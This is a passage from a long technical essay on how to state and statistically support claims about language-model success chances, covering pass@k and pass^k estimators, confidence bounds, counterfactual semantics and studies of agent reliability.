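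An automated judge decided which answers were harmful, and its chance of making at least one mistake also grows with the number of answers. A judge that wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers would have about a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 10,000. The exact percentages are therefore less certain than the general finding that one safe answer is poor evidence that a model will never give an unsafe one.

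Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues also sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by how likely the original model is to produce it, relative to the altered one. This lets them estimate chances of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

Evaluators also have to predict what will happen on requests they have not tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. For forecasts over 10,000 queries, its better method's average error on a logarithmic scale fell from 2.15 with 100 test queries to 1.29 with 1,000. Even the smaller error means a typical forecast was wrong by a factor of three or more.

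### Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs

Evaluators don't know p, so they have to estimate pass@k. They could make k runs, note whether any succeeded, and repeat this many times, but that wastes information. The usual method is to make n runs, where n is at least k, and count the successes, c. The estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

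estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model succeeds on 3 of 10 runs and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs, and 21 of them use only the seven failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.917. Putting the observed rate of 0.3 straight into the formula would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 0.832, and that method is too low on average.

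The estimate from groups is unbiased, meaning that it equals the true pass@k on average over many repetitions of the procedure. A single estimate can still be far off. The weak model's true pass@5 is 0.049, but with ten runs, about nine times in ten no run succeeds and the estimate is 0. Most of the other times, one run succeeds and the estimate is 0.5.

This estimator comes from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on Codex, a model for writing code. In *Beyond Pass@k*, Jiang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) stress that it requires n independent attempts at the task, and they criticise programs that count unit tests instead. Counting tests gives a single patch that passes 4 of its 10 tests a pass@5 of 0.976, and one that passes 2 of 5 a perfect 1, although both patches failed. Most of their data is synthetic, so it does not show how common the mistake is. In a trial on five real software issues,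 though, a coding agent passed 80 percent of the tests on average but fully resolved only one issue.

### Treating pass@k as a measure of capability

Researchers now use pass@k well beyond code. *AGPO* (2026) reports that recent work has widely adopted it as the measure of a model's "reasoning capability boundary". *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as a test of whether a correct line of reasoning exists "anywhere within the model's output distribution", and uses k = 8. But eight runs cannot establish that, because a model with a 0.01 chance of solving a problem will fail all eight about 92 percent of the time. And if existence were the standard, UNIFORM would meet it on every problem whose answer fits its length limit.

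The choice of k matters most in a dispute about training. Many developers improve models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained this way beat the versions without this training at small k, but fell behind once k reached the tens or hundreds. One interpretation is that the training makes a model more reliable on some problems but less likely to solve others that it could occasionally solve before.

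A made-up example shows how the two results can both hold. Before training, a model has a 0.1 chance per try of solving each problem on a test. Afterwards, it has a 0.8 chance on half of them and a 0.001 chance on the rest. Its pass@1 has risen from 0.1 to about 0.4, while its pass@256 has fallen from almost 1 to about 0.61. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) therefore recommends reporting results for several values of k, from 1 to 256. It describes a fall in pass@256 as a sign that training has "shrunk the reachable set". In this example, though, the trained model might still solve each problem. For half of them, correct solutions have only become too improbable to show up reliably in 256 tries.

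Agents can show a different pattern. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) adds a second limit to pass@k, which caps how far an agent may interact with its environment. It points out that training can let an agent solve new problems while lowering its single-try success rate on others.

Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in an earlier paper also called *Beyond Pass@k*, object that a high score at large k may reflect guessing. On one set of probability problems, the test answers took only 30 different values, and an untrained model reached a pass@k of 1 with 8,192 tries. Random guessing among 30 values would produce at least one right answer in 100 tries about 97 percent of the time. For similar reasons, *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at k = 32.

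Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. They compare model A, which solves each problem with probability 0.5, with model B, which always solves half the problems and never solves the others.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.999 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1). At k = 1, all thresholds count equally. At k = 100, thresholds below 0.01 carry 63 percent of the weight, so the score mostly reflects whether the model solves each problem at least occasionally. The threshold can change which training method looks better. On unfamiliar mathematics problems, GRPO reached a 0.2 chance of success on 22.7 percent of problems and GSPO on 20.3 percent.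 At a threshold of 0.8, GSPO led by 15.4 percent to 12.0 percent.

For a single problem, pass@k depends only on p, not on how many ways the model has of solving it. To test whether this matters in practice, Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, trained a small model on school mathematics in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by fine-tuning on its own shortest correct answers. Reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@1 (0.634 against 0.571), but the wording of its correct solutions was about 15 percent less varied. At k = 32 the scores were 0.969 and 0.972, too close to separate the methods. On 100 harder problems, neither method improved on the original model. The results may not carry over to larger models, but they show why a good pass@k is not evidence that a model has kept a variety of solutions.

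A single success can also be too little evidence of capability. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) examined 22 models that each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 22.5 percent of the 2,286 model-task pairs with three runs, the model both succeeded and failed at least once. Lee takes the successes as evidence that the model is capable of the task and attributes the failures to random drift away from the usual way of solving it. This is plausible where a model succeeded twice, but less so for the 267 pairs with only one success. A model with a 0.05 chance of success gets a mixed result in three runs about 14 percent of the time, so some of those 267 successes may have been lucky. In those cases, the developer could truthfully say that the model might succeed at the task, but not that it can be expected to.

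## Putting the probability into the conditional

"It would succeed" is hard to defend for a model that fails one run in ten, and "it might succeed" is true of almost any model. A developer can avoid both problems by putting the probability into the consequent:

If someone gave the model this task under these conditions, it would have a success chance of at least t.

Here t is a number, and the conditions include the wording of the prompt and the sampling settings. This chance conditional is true of the 0.9 model if t is 0.85 and false if t is 0.95. Unlike the plain "would" claim, it doesn't depend on how a single run turns out. The golfer who missed an easy putt still had a high chance of sinking it, and if a model with a 0.01 chance of producing a working patch happens to produce one, its chance was still only 0.01.

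### Why the argument from chance does not apply

The argument from chance relies on the clash between "it would succeed" and "it might fail". But "it would have a 0.9 chance of success" is compatible with "it might fail". Hájek hears no conflict between "would very probably" and "might not". If anything, the first suggests the second, because a speaker who knew failure was impossible would normally say something stronger than "very probably".

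A sceptic would need a different premise to use clash against the chance conditional, such as "if someone ran the model, it might have a success chance below 0.85". This premise is false once the antecedent names the model, the prompt and the settings, because together they fix the probability of every possible output, and so the total probability of the successful ones. The random numbers determine which output appears but don't change its probability.

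The sceptic has a case if the antecedent leaves open something that affects the chance. "If someone asked the model to fix the bug" covers both the wording that gives the model a 0.8 chance of success and the wording that gives it a 0.9 chance. The model might have a chance of only 0.8, so it is false that the model would have a chance of at least 0.85. The developer can solve this by naming the better wording or by saying how often users choose each one.

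A very broad antecedent may not give the consequent a definite chance. Hájek's example is "if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy", which covers cases where Oswald missed, joined the Secret Service or never existed. He doubts that this mix of cases gives any definite chance that someone else would have killed Kennedy. "If someone gave the model a coding task" has the same problem until the developer specifies which tasks, and in what proportions.

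The chance conditional doesn't require a view on whether deterministic samplers have real chances. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, treats each run as deterministic and draws the seed from a stated distribution. The chance of success is the total probability of the seeds that lead to success. Someone who thinks only physical randomness produces real chances can still accept this number.

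It is better to state the chance openly than to make a very high chance the truth condition of the plain "would" claim, as Leitgeb does. Hájek points out that if "would" meant nearly the same as "would very probably", then "would very probably succeed" would mean nearly the same as "would very probably very probably succeed", and so on. Also, if the chance conditional is true and someone runs the model under the stated conditions, then that run has a success chance of at least t. Leitgeb has to give up the corresponding inference for "would".

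### Two places for the chance

In "It would have a 0.9 chance of success", the chance is part of what would be the case, while in "there is a 0.9 chance that it would succeed", it is the chance that a plain "would" claim is true. The two sentences sound similar, and Kocurek treats them as equivalent, using imaging, but they can differ in several ways.

The second sentence requires that a plain "would" claim can be true while the outcome is unsettled. On Hájek's condition, "it would succeed" has no chance of being true of the 0.9 model. Dorothy Edgington holds that counterfactuals have probabilities but are neither true nor false. Hájek objects that nobody could then win or lose a bet on one. The chance conditional is safer because Hájek can accept it as true, and Edgington can give it a probability of 1 when the stated conditions guarantee the chance.

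The two sentences also differ if speakers hold different facts fixed. Dorr (2024) states an equation for counterfactuals that hold fixed the laws of nature and history up to a time t, and nothing more:

Ch_t(if A, would C) = Ch_t(C | A)

The equation applies whenever the conditional chance on the right is defined. (Here t is a time, not the threshold.) Now suppose that the 0.8 wording has just failed, and an engineer asks whether the 0.9 wording would have worked with the same random numbers. She is holding fixed random draws that were made after the run began. If the two wordings' failures overlap as much as possible, the probability that the better wording would have succeeded is only 0.5. A run with the better wording would still have had a 0.9 chance of success before the sampler drew any numbers.

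Conditional chances can mislead if the decision to run the model depends on something that also affects success. Suppose a random process assigns a service to one of two servers each night. The model has a 0.95 chance of success on one and a 0.75 chance on the other, which runs an older version. The staff send the bug only on nights when they get the better server. Given that someone sends the bug, the chance of success is 0.95. But if someone had sent it on one of the other nights, the chance would have been 0.75. *Probabilities of Counterfactuals Are Counterfactual Probabilities* (Santorio 2025) argues that the probability of a counterfactual is the chance of its consequent when we suppose its antecedent counterfactually, and that it is a mistake to treat this as a conditional chance. An evaluator who takes success rates from usage logs can easily make this mistake.

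Finally, people often use "there is a 0.9 chance" to express their own confidence. Schultheis, in *Counterfactual Probability*, describes a coin that nobody flipped. If you think its chance of heads was equally likely to be 30 percent or 60 percent, you should be 45 percent confident that it would have landed heads, even though you know its chance of heads was not 45 percent. Similarly, an evaluator who doesn't know which of the two servers a request would reach, and thinks them equally likely, should be 85 percent confident that the model would succeed. But she should be only 50 percent confident that the request would reach a server where the model's chance of success is at least 0.85.

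Her confidence follows from what Schultheis calls Skyrms' Thesis, the rule that confidence in a counterfactual should equal the expected chance. Schultheis proves that this rule cannot hold for every rational person in every state of information. If it did, anyone unsure whether a model would have succeeded would have to be certain that its chance of success was either 0 or 1.

The rule fails when an evaluator who knows that the chance was 0.9 learns from a perfectly reliable source that a run that was never made would have succeeded. She is then certain of the counterfactual, but still knows that the chance was 0.9. Schultheis replaces the rule with one that depends on context. For a capability claim, it is simpler to put the chance in the consequent, where it stays at 0.9 whatever the evaluator learns about a particular run.

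### Choosing the threshold

The right value of t depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a working patch is worth B and a faulty one costs L, in the same units. Using a model with success chance p is worthwhile on average if p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means that

p > L / (B + L)

In the table below, a good patch saves an engineer one hour, and a faulty patch that reaches users wastes 19 hours. Both kinds of check catch every faulty patch. The time spent on a check is subtracted from the hour a good patch saves, and it is the only time lost on a faulty patch.

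| What happens to the patch | B, in hours | L, in hours | Success chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to users | 1 | 19 | Above 0.95 |
| An engineer checks it for six minutes | 0.9 | 0.1 | Above 0.1 |
| A program checks it in 3.6 seconds | 0.999 | 0.001 | Above 0.001 |

The model with a 0.9 chance of success is not good enough for the first arrangement but easily good enough for the second. A model with a 0.01 chance is useful only with the automatic check. For a dangerous ability, such as writing working malware, an evaluator may set t very low because even rare successes matter.

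One objection is that any threshold is arbitrary. If t is 0.95, a model with a chance of 0.951 has the capability and one with a chance of 0.949 lacks it, although hardly anyone could tell them apart in use. One reply is that "can" is vague in the same way as "tall". No exact height separates tall people from the rest, but some people are clearly tall. Schwarz similarly suggests that "it would probably succeed" is true when the chance is above a threshold that depends on context. Another reply is that the purpose often determines the threshold, as the costs in the table do.

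Both replies are right, but they are hardly needed for the chance conditional, which includes the probability itself. Two people can agree that the 0.9 model has a 0.9 chance of fixing the bug but disagree about whether it "can" fix it. Their disagreement is about what to call the ability or what they need the model for. An arbitrary threshold does harm when a report calls a model "capable" without giving t, or when a developer picks t after seeing the results so that a favoured model passes.

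### Each task and all tasks

If a model has a 0.99 chance of success on each of 100 independent tasks, its chance of success on all of them is 0.99^100, or about 0.366. A high chance of success on each task therefore does not imply a high chance of success on all of them.

Agglomeration still holds when the probability is inside the conditional. From "it would have a 0.99 chance on task 1", "it would have a 0.99 chance on task 2" and so on, we can infer that it would have a 0.99 chance on each task, but not that it would have a 0.99 chance of completing the whole set, because none of the premises is about the whole set. The plain "would" claims led to a contradiction because "it would succeed on each task" means that it would succeed on all of them.

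The inference does hold in the other direction. If a model has at least a 0.9 chance of solving all 100 tasks, it has at least a 0.9 chance of solving each one. But if the tasks are independent and equally hard, the model needs about a 0.99895 chance of solving each task, or roughly one failure in 950 attempts, to have a 0.9 chance of solving them all.

Without independence, the chance of solving all 100 tasks could be anywhere from 0 to 0.99. If the only failures come from an outage that makes every task fail, the chance is 0.99. If the model fails exactly one task, chosen at random, on every run, each task still has a 0.99 chance of success but the model never solves them all.

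Software engineers already define reliability in terms of a series of tasks. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, define a language model's reliability as

R(n, π) = the probability that n future tasks, drawn independently from π, all succeed

Here π is an "operational profile", a probability distribution that reflects how often users bring each kind of task. Since the draws are independent, R(n, π) equals R(1, π)ⁿ. The definition assumes every task starts in a new session, so it does not cover an agent that carries memory from one task to the next, because an early mistake could then spoil later work.

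### What an average leaves open

Very different models can score 90 percent on a large set of tasks. Suppose an even model has a 0.9 chance on every task, while a patchy model always solves nine tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest. The table shows each model's chance of passing each of four tests. In the last test, the model gets two runs and passes if either succeeds.

| Test | Even model | Patchy model |
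|---|---|---|
| One run of a random task | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| One run of each of ten random tasks, all succeed | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Ten runs of one random task, all succeed | 0.35 | 0.9 |
| Two runs of one random task, at least one succeeds | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The reliability measure R(10, π) is 0.35 for both models because it uses a new random task each time. Distinguishing the models requires repeated runs of the same task.

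Both models support the conditional "if someone gave the model a task drawn at random from this set, it would have a 0.9 chance of success". Only the even model supports the stronger claim that, for *every* task in the set, it would have a 0.9 chance of success if someone gave it that task. The patchy model instead supports the claim that, for nine tenths of the tasks, it would be certain to succeed if someone gave it that task.

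Which model is better depends on the user. Someone who can recognise the patchy model's bad tasks in advance can give them to a person and rely on the model for the rest. But someone whose only task is one of the bad ones gets nothing from the model, despite its average of 0.9.

An average does limit how many of the individual chances can be low. If the average is 0.9, then at most a fifth of the tasks can have a success chance of 0.5 or lower, since a larger share would pull the average below 0.9 even if the model always solved every other task. At most a tenth can have a chance of zero.

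Schwarz's example about Spain joining the Allies or the Axis also works with "probably", because an outcome can be likely over a range of cases without being likely in each of them.

Still, listeners often infer the specific claims, especially when the speaker lists the cases. If a developer says that the model would probably succeed on "a Python or a Fortran bug", many people will assume it is good at both. Suppose the success chance is 0.95 for Python and 0.7 for Fortran, and 80 percent of the bugs in the developer's profile are in Python. The average chance is then 0.9, but it would be only 0.825 for a team whose bugs are half Fortran. The developer should therefore report the success chance for each language and the mix of bugs behind the average.

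### How many attempts it takes

A model with a low chance of success on each run may still be reliable if it can try again. To compare models that need different numbers of attempts, Sunehag defines a "reliable work budget" as the smallest amount of work that gives a system a required probability of returning an acceptable answer. The work includes generating the candidates, testing them and choosing which one to return.

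If attempts are independent, each succeeds with probability p, and a perfect check recognises success, the number needed for an overall success probability of α is

k = ln(1 − α) / ln(1 − p), rounded up to a whole number

In Sunehag's example, two versions of a model succeed with probability 1/10 and 2/5 per attempt. The first needs 22 attempts to have at least a 90 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and the second needs 5. The same formula gives the other figures below.

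| Chance per attempt | Attempts for 90 percent | Attempts for 99 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 2 |

The two versions in the example can produce the same answer with the same amount of work if someone dictates the right tokens to them, so "might succeed" is true of both. The budget shows how much they differ in practice, and it also lets us compare their costs. If an attempt costs one cent with the first version and five cents with the second, reaching a 90 percent chance of success costs 22 cents with the first and 25 cents with the second, so the less reliable version is slightly cheaper.

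Retries should count towards a success claim only if the system itself selects the answer. Sunehag scores only the output the system returns, so a correct draft it discards does not count. If an engineer reads 22 patches and picks the one that works, the 90 percent figure describes the model together with the engineer.

The failed attempts must also be harmless or easy to undo. A model that edits a copy of some code can start again from a clean copy, but an agent that has emailed a customer or deleted the only copy of a file cannot. The limit on attempts must also be one that users will allow, because a claim based on 230 attempts is no use to someone whose product makes only one attempt.

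The formula also fails if the same obstacle blocks every attempt. For the patchy model, extra attempts at one of its bad tasks achieve nothing. An evaluator therefore cannot infer from an average success rate of 0.9 over many tasks that two attempts would raise it to 0.99.

The quality of the check limits what retries can achieve. Sunehag calls a test sound if every output that passes it meets the real goal, and complete if every output that meets the goal passes. Unit tests are often complete but not sound. A program that merely stores the right answers for the tested inputs can pass them all and fail on every other input.

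Suppose the goal is a patch that is correct on all inputs, and the 0.9 model produces one on nine runs in ten. Its tests accept every correct patch and a fifth of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the system returns a correct patch with probability 0.9, returns a wrong one with probability 0.02, and tries again with probability 0.08. Even with unlimited retries, it ends with a correct patch only 0.9 / 0.92 of the time, or about 97.8 percent, so reaching 99 percent would require a better test.

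### A template for the claim

A complete success claim can take this form:

If someone ran [model] on [prompt, or a prompt drawn from a stated distribution] with [sampler and settings], [number of attempts] and [method of choosing the output], the chance that the chosen output passed [success test] would be at least [t].

The "model" includes any program around it that writes prompts, runs tests or selects answers. Sunehag notes that the same text can count as outside help when we judge the model alone, but as part of the system's own work when we judge the whole program. A developer should therefore say which system the claim is about and use the same one throughout. The sampler entry should also say how the system gets its seeds. Otherwise a developer could choose a seed that happens to produce a success.

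Here are two ways to fill in the template, the first for the 0.9 model and the second for an imagined product.

| Part of the claim | One bug | A range of bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A named version, without tools | The same version, with a program that runs tests |
| Prompt | The exact text of the 0.9 wording | A bug drawn at random from a published list, in a fixed prompt format |
| Sampler | Temperature 1, no truncation, a new random seed | The same, with a new seed for each attempt |
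| Attempts | One | Up to three; the program returns the first patch that passes the visible tests |
| Success test | The failing test passes and no other test breaks | The patch also passes tests that the program cannot see |
| t | 0.85 | 0.9 |

The evidence should support the value of t, which could be, for example, a lower confidence bound from repeated runs. This is why the first claim uses 0.85 even though the true chance is 0.9. The words "drawn at random" make the second claim about an average. If the developer means that the model has at least a 0.9 chance on every bug on the list, the claim should use "any bug on the list" instead, and the developer needs evidence about each bug.

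## Supporting the claim with repeated runs

A developer who says that a model would have a success chance of at least t needs a record of runs to support that claim. The highest t that the runs can support depends on how many there were, how many failed, and whether they were independent.

### What one success proves

Suppose someone runs the model on the bug once and the patch works. On both Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories, that single run makes it true that if someone ran the model, it would succeed. This follows from a rule called And-to-If, or True-True, on which "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true whenever A and C are both true.

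The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one example where a coin landing heads seems to support a counterfactual and one where it doesn't. In the first, a friend tells you that you would win if you bet on heads. You bet, the coin lands heads, and it seems fair for your friend to say "See, I was right!" In the second, someone reasons that a fair coin was flipped and landed heads, so if it had been flipped, it would have landed heads, which sounds like bad reasoning. Lewis and Stalnaker accept this inference and explain its oddness by what speakers normally convey. Jonathan Bennett preferred to allow that other worlds can be as close as the actual one. On his view, a successful run doesn't settle whether the model would succeed, because the run may fail in an equally close world.

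Hájek's chance condition also conflicts with And-to-If, since the chance of success before the run was below 1. Kocurek keeps And-to-If for ordinary claims but gives it up for claims about chances. Suppose a run is going to succeed but still has some chance of failing. By And-to-If, if it succeeded, it would have a chance of failing. By Chance Ensures Could, it follows that if it succeeded, it could fail. That is absurd, so one of the two principles has to go, and Kocurek rejects And-to-If.

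An evaluator does not need to settle this dispute, because even if the rule is right, one success is limited evidence of how high the chance of success is. It favours a chance of 0.9 over a chance of 0.01 by 90 to 1, but over a chance of 0.8 by only 9 to 8. These ratios hold only if the evaluator would also have reported a failure. A developer who runs a model until a patch works, and then reports only that patch, will eventually get a success from any model whose chance is above zero, so the report supports only the claim that the model "might succeed".

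### How many runs a threshold needs

The standard method asks which success chances would make the observed record surprising. Suppose c of n independent runs succeed. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of p at which a model would have only a 5 percent chance of doing at least this well:

Σ_{j=c}^{n} C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j) = 0.05

If every run succeeds, only the last term of the sum is left, so pⁿ = 0.05 and the bound is 0.05^(1/n). For ten successes in ten runs, the bound is 0.05^(1/10), or about 0.74. For one success in one run, it is 0.05.

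The 95 percent describes the method. An evaluator who always uses it will report a bound above the true chance in at most one evaluation in twenty.

To support a chance above 0.99, an evaluator needs 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. (The benchmark on which the high-chance rule for "would" broke down had a length of 299 for the same reason.) To support a chance above 0.999, the evaluator needs 2,995 runs without a failure. A single failure substantially increases the number of runs needed.

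| Success chance to support | Runs needed with no failures | Runs needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 19 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 |

A model's chance of success has to be above the threshold for it to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails once in a thousand runs would fail at least once in 299 runs about a quarter of the time. A model with a 0.9 chance of success gets through 19 runs without a failure only about 14 percent of the time, so requiring 19 straight successes is a poor way to show that its chance is at least 0.85. With 300 runs, 266 successes are enough to support 0.85, and the same model gets at least that many about four times in five.

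The evaluator should fix the number of runs beforehand. Suppose she plans 19, sees one failure, and continues to 30 to try to qualify under the last column. A model whose chance of success is exactly 0.85 would then pass about 7 percent of the time, above the intended limit of 5 percent, and further extensions would raise that rate.

Many evaluations use a quicker formula based on the normal distribution, which Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* for tests with many questions. When each result is a success or a failure, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), where s is the success rate and n is the number of results, and the 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way. For ten successes in ten runs, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 1 to 1, as if ten runs had proved that the model never fails. The exact bound remains valid with so few runs.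 *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, a position paper, accepts normal-based formulas for benchmarks with thousands of examples but finds that they usually understate the uncertainty dramatically on small ones.

### When runs are not independent

The calculation assumes that every run has the same chance of success and that, given this chance, the runs are independent. These assumptions are easy to break without noticing.

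If the software is deterministic and every run uses the same seed, 300 runs will produce the same result 300 times. The same happens when a service stores its answers and returns them for repeated prompts. (Storing only the model's intermediate calculations for the prompt is harmless, because the service still samples a new answer.) An agent that edits files may leave its patch on the disk, so that the next run finds the bug already fixed. Or the test server may go down for an hour, so that thirty good patches in a row are recorded as failures. Microsoft (2026) describes a developer and a colleague who run the same evaluation on their own machines and get different scores. It attributes the difference to features of the environment that most evaluations don't account for.

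Shared prompts matter when the claim is about users' requests in general. Suppose an evaluator picks ten wordings at random and runs each one 30 times. Results under the same wording resemble each other, so these 300 runs carry less information than one run each of 300 wordings. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the "design effect", which *GYROval* applies to language models:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (m − 1)

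Here m is the number of runs per wording, and ρ is the correlation between results that share a wording. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 29 = 3.9, and the 300 runs give about as much information as 77 independent runs. If the claim names one exact wording, this reduction doesn't apply, because all the runs are supposed to share that wording.

### Variation within a task and between tasks

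A claim about a range of bugs faces two kinds of chance variation. The model may do better or worse on the same bug from run to run, and the evaluator may happen to pick easy or hard bugs. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls these prediction noise and data noise. The two variances add up to the total. With n randomly chosen tasks and K runs of each, the average score has

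variance = (variance between tasks + average variance within a task / K) / n

The two extremes are the even model, which has a 0.9 chance of solving each task, and the patchy model, which always solves nine tenths of the tasks and never solves the rest.

| Model | Variance between tasks | Variance within a task | Standard error, 100 tasks, 1 run each | Standard error, 100 tasks, 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
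| Even | 0 | 0.09 | 0.030 | 0.009 |
| Patchy | 0.09 | 0 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

Repeating the runs makes the even model's average much more precise but doesn't help the patchy model's, which only more tasks can improve. Most models lie somewhere in between. In one of Miller's examples, the chances of success are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 across questions. Compared with one run per question, two runs cut the variance of the average by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds.

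Wang compared pairs of models on real benchmarks and found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was about twice as large, based on 1,000 answers to each problem. Repeated runs can therefore help an evaluator a lot in judging which of two models is better.

Treating all the runs as one big sample makes the standard error too small. If an evaluator runs the patchy model ten times on each of 30 random tasks and puts all 300 results into the formula, the standard error comes out as √(0.09/300), or 0.017. But the nine repeats of each task add no information about other tasks, so the correct figure is √(0.09/30), or 0.055. Miller recommends averaging the runs of each question first and computing the standard error from those averages. Related questions need a similar correction. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about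 each passage, allowing for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large.

The running example is simpler because the claim concerns one specified bug. There is no variation between tasks to account for, so all 300 runs can go into the binomial calculation.

### Why temperature zero answers a different question

Miller warns against running the model once at temperature zero to avoid repeated runs, unless the evaluator wants to study that setting, and gives two small examples. Both use true/false questions that the model answers with a single token.

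In one example, the model's chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly between 1/3 and 1 across the questions, so its average score is 2/3. At temperature zero it always gives the more probable answer, which is correct whenever that chance is above 1/2. This is true of (1 − 1/2) / (1 − 1/3) = 3/4 of the questions, so the score rises to 3/4. Testing at temperature zero therefore removes the sampling noise but overstates the model's average score at temperature 1.

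In the other example, the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the average is 1/2 at both temperatures. But every question now gets a score of 0 or 1 instead of something in between, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The evaluator has turned noise that repeated runs could reduce into noise that they can't. (*GYROval* cites the variance from this example and the averages from the other as if they belonged to one case.)

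On a single true/false question, a run at temperature zero shows only whether the model's chance of success at temperature 1 is above or below one half, so a success is compatible with a chance of 0.51 or 0.99. A temperature-zero run shows even less when answers are long. Greedy decoding may always produce the same working patch, but at temperature 1 the model would almost never write that exact patch, so its chance of success would depend on all the other patches it might write.

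### The chance that every run succeeds

Customers who rely on a model every day care more about whether it will succeed ten times out of ten than whether it can succeed once in ten tries. Pass^k measures the probability that all k runs of a task succeed. Yao and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75 percent of runs, and therefore succeeds three times in a row only about 42 percent of the time. For the model with a 0.9 chance of success, pass^10 is about 0.35.

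To estimate it from n runs with c successes, we take the share of all groups of k runs that contain no failure:

estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 8 successes in 10 runs, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three runs contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.467. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.512, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average. For a benchmark, the evaluator computes the estimate for each task and then averages the estimates. Averaging the success rates first and raising the result to the power k would give 0.35 for the patchy model at k = 10, when the right answer is 0.9.

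### Two studies of agents

Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, ran agents repeatedly on the same tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday work on a desktop computer. A strong agent, Agent S3 running on GPT-5, succeeded at least once in ten tries on about 78 percent of the tasks (pass@10) and succeeded every time on about 36 percent (pass^10). It had mixed results on about 42 percent and never succeeded on about 22 percent. A developer who quoted only the pass@10 would hide the fact that the agent failed at least once on more than half of the tasks counted as solved.

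In most of the study's other comparisons, which use three runs per task, the same agent succeeded on 57.6 percent of runs and had a pass^3 of 45.4 percent. If every task had the same success chance, pass^3 would be only 0.576³, or about 19 percent, so the tasks must differ widely in difficulty. Three runs also give little information about any one task, since even three successes put a lower bound of only 0.37 on its success chance.

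The study tried several ways of making the agents more consistent. Running them at temperature zero with batch-invariant software raised pass^3 for two smaller models, from 12.5 to 18.0 percent and from 15.2 to 20.5 percent, but lowered it for a third, from 22.2 to 16.6 percent. All three still succeeded on some runs of the same task and failed on others, presumably because the desktop doesn't behave identically each time. When the experimenters varied cosmetic details such as the wallpaper, cursor size and dock position, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2 to 55.7 percent, GPT-5's fell by less, and Kimi's hardly changed.

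Clearer instructions helped more. One task asked for a note on a slide, which an agent could reasonably read as a comment, but the grading program checked for speaker notes. After the experimenters rewrote the tasks to state what the grader checked, the GPT-5 agent's pass^3 rose from 45.4 to 57.6 percent. Some of a model's apparent unreliability therefore comes from guessing differently at what an unclear request means, which is another reason to include the exact prompt and success test in a success claim.

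Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general assistant tasks from a benchmark called GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench, five times each, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it. They define outcome consistency as

C_out = (1/T) × Σ_t (2p̂_t − 1)²

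where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the success rate on task t. A task contributes 1 if all five runs end the same way, 0.36 if four do and 0.04 if three do. It contributes 1 even if all five runs fail, so a useless model can be perfectly consistent. The measure also comes out too high when there are few runs. A model with a 0.9 chance on every task should score 0.64, but with five runs its expected score is about 0.71.

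Outcome consistency was nevertheless low for all the models, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, while overall reliability improved only a little, more on τ-bench than on GAIA. Overall reliability is an average that also covers how well a model predicts its own success, how well it handles faults and rephrased requests, and how much its costs vary. Its slow improvement therefore doesn't show that pass^k has barely improved. Rabanser and colleagues also note that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at higher temperatures, which sometimes give the best accuracy.

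### Reporting errors

A reader can often spot a weak success claim without rerunning anything.

| Error | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Reporting the best of several evaluations | The report doesn't say how many there were, and repeats tend to score lower |
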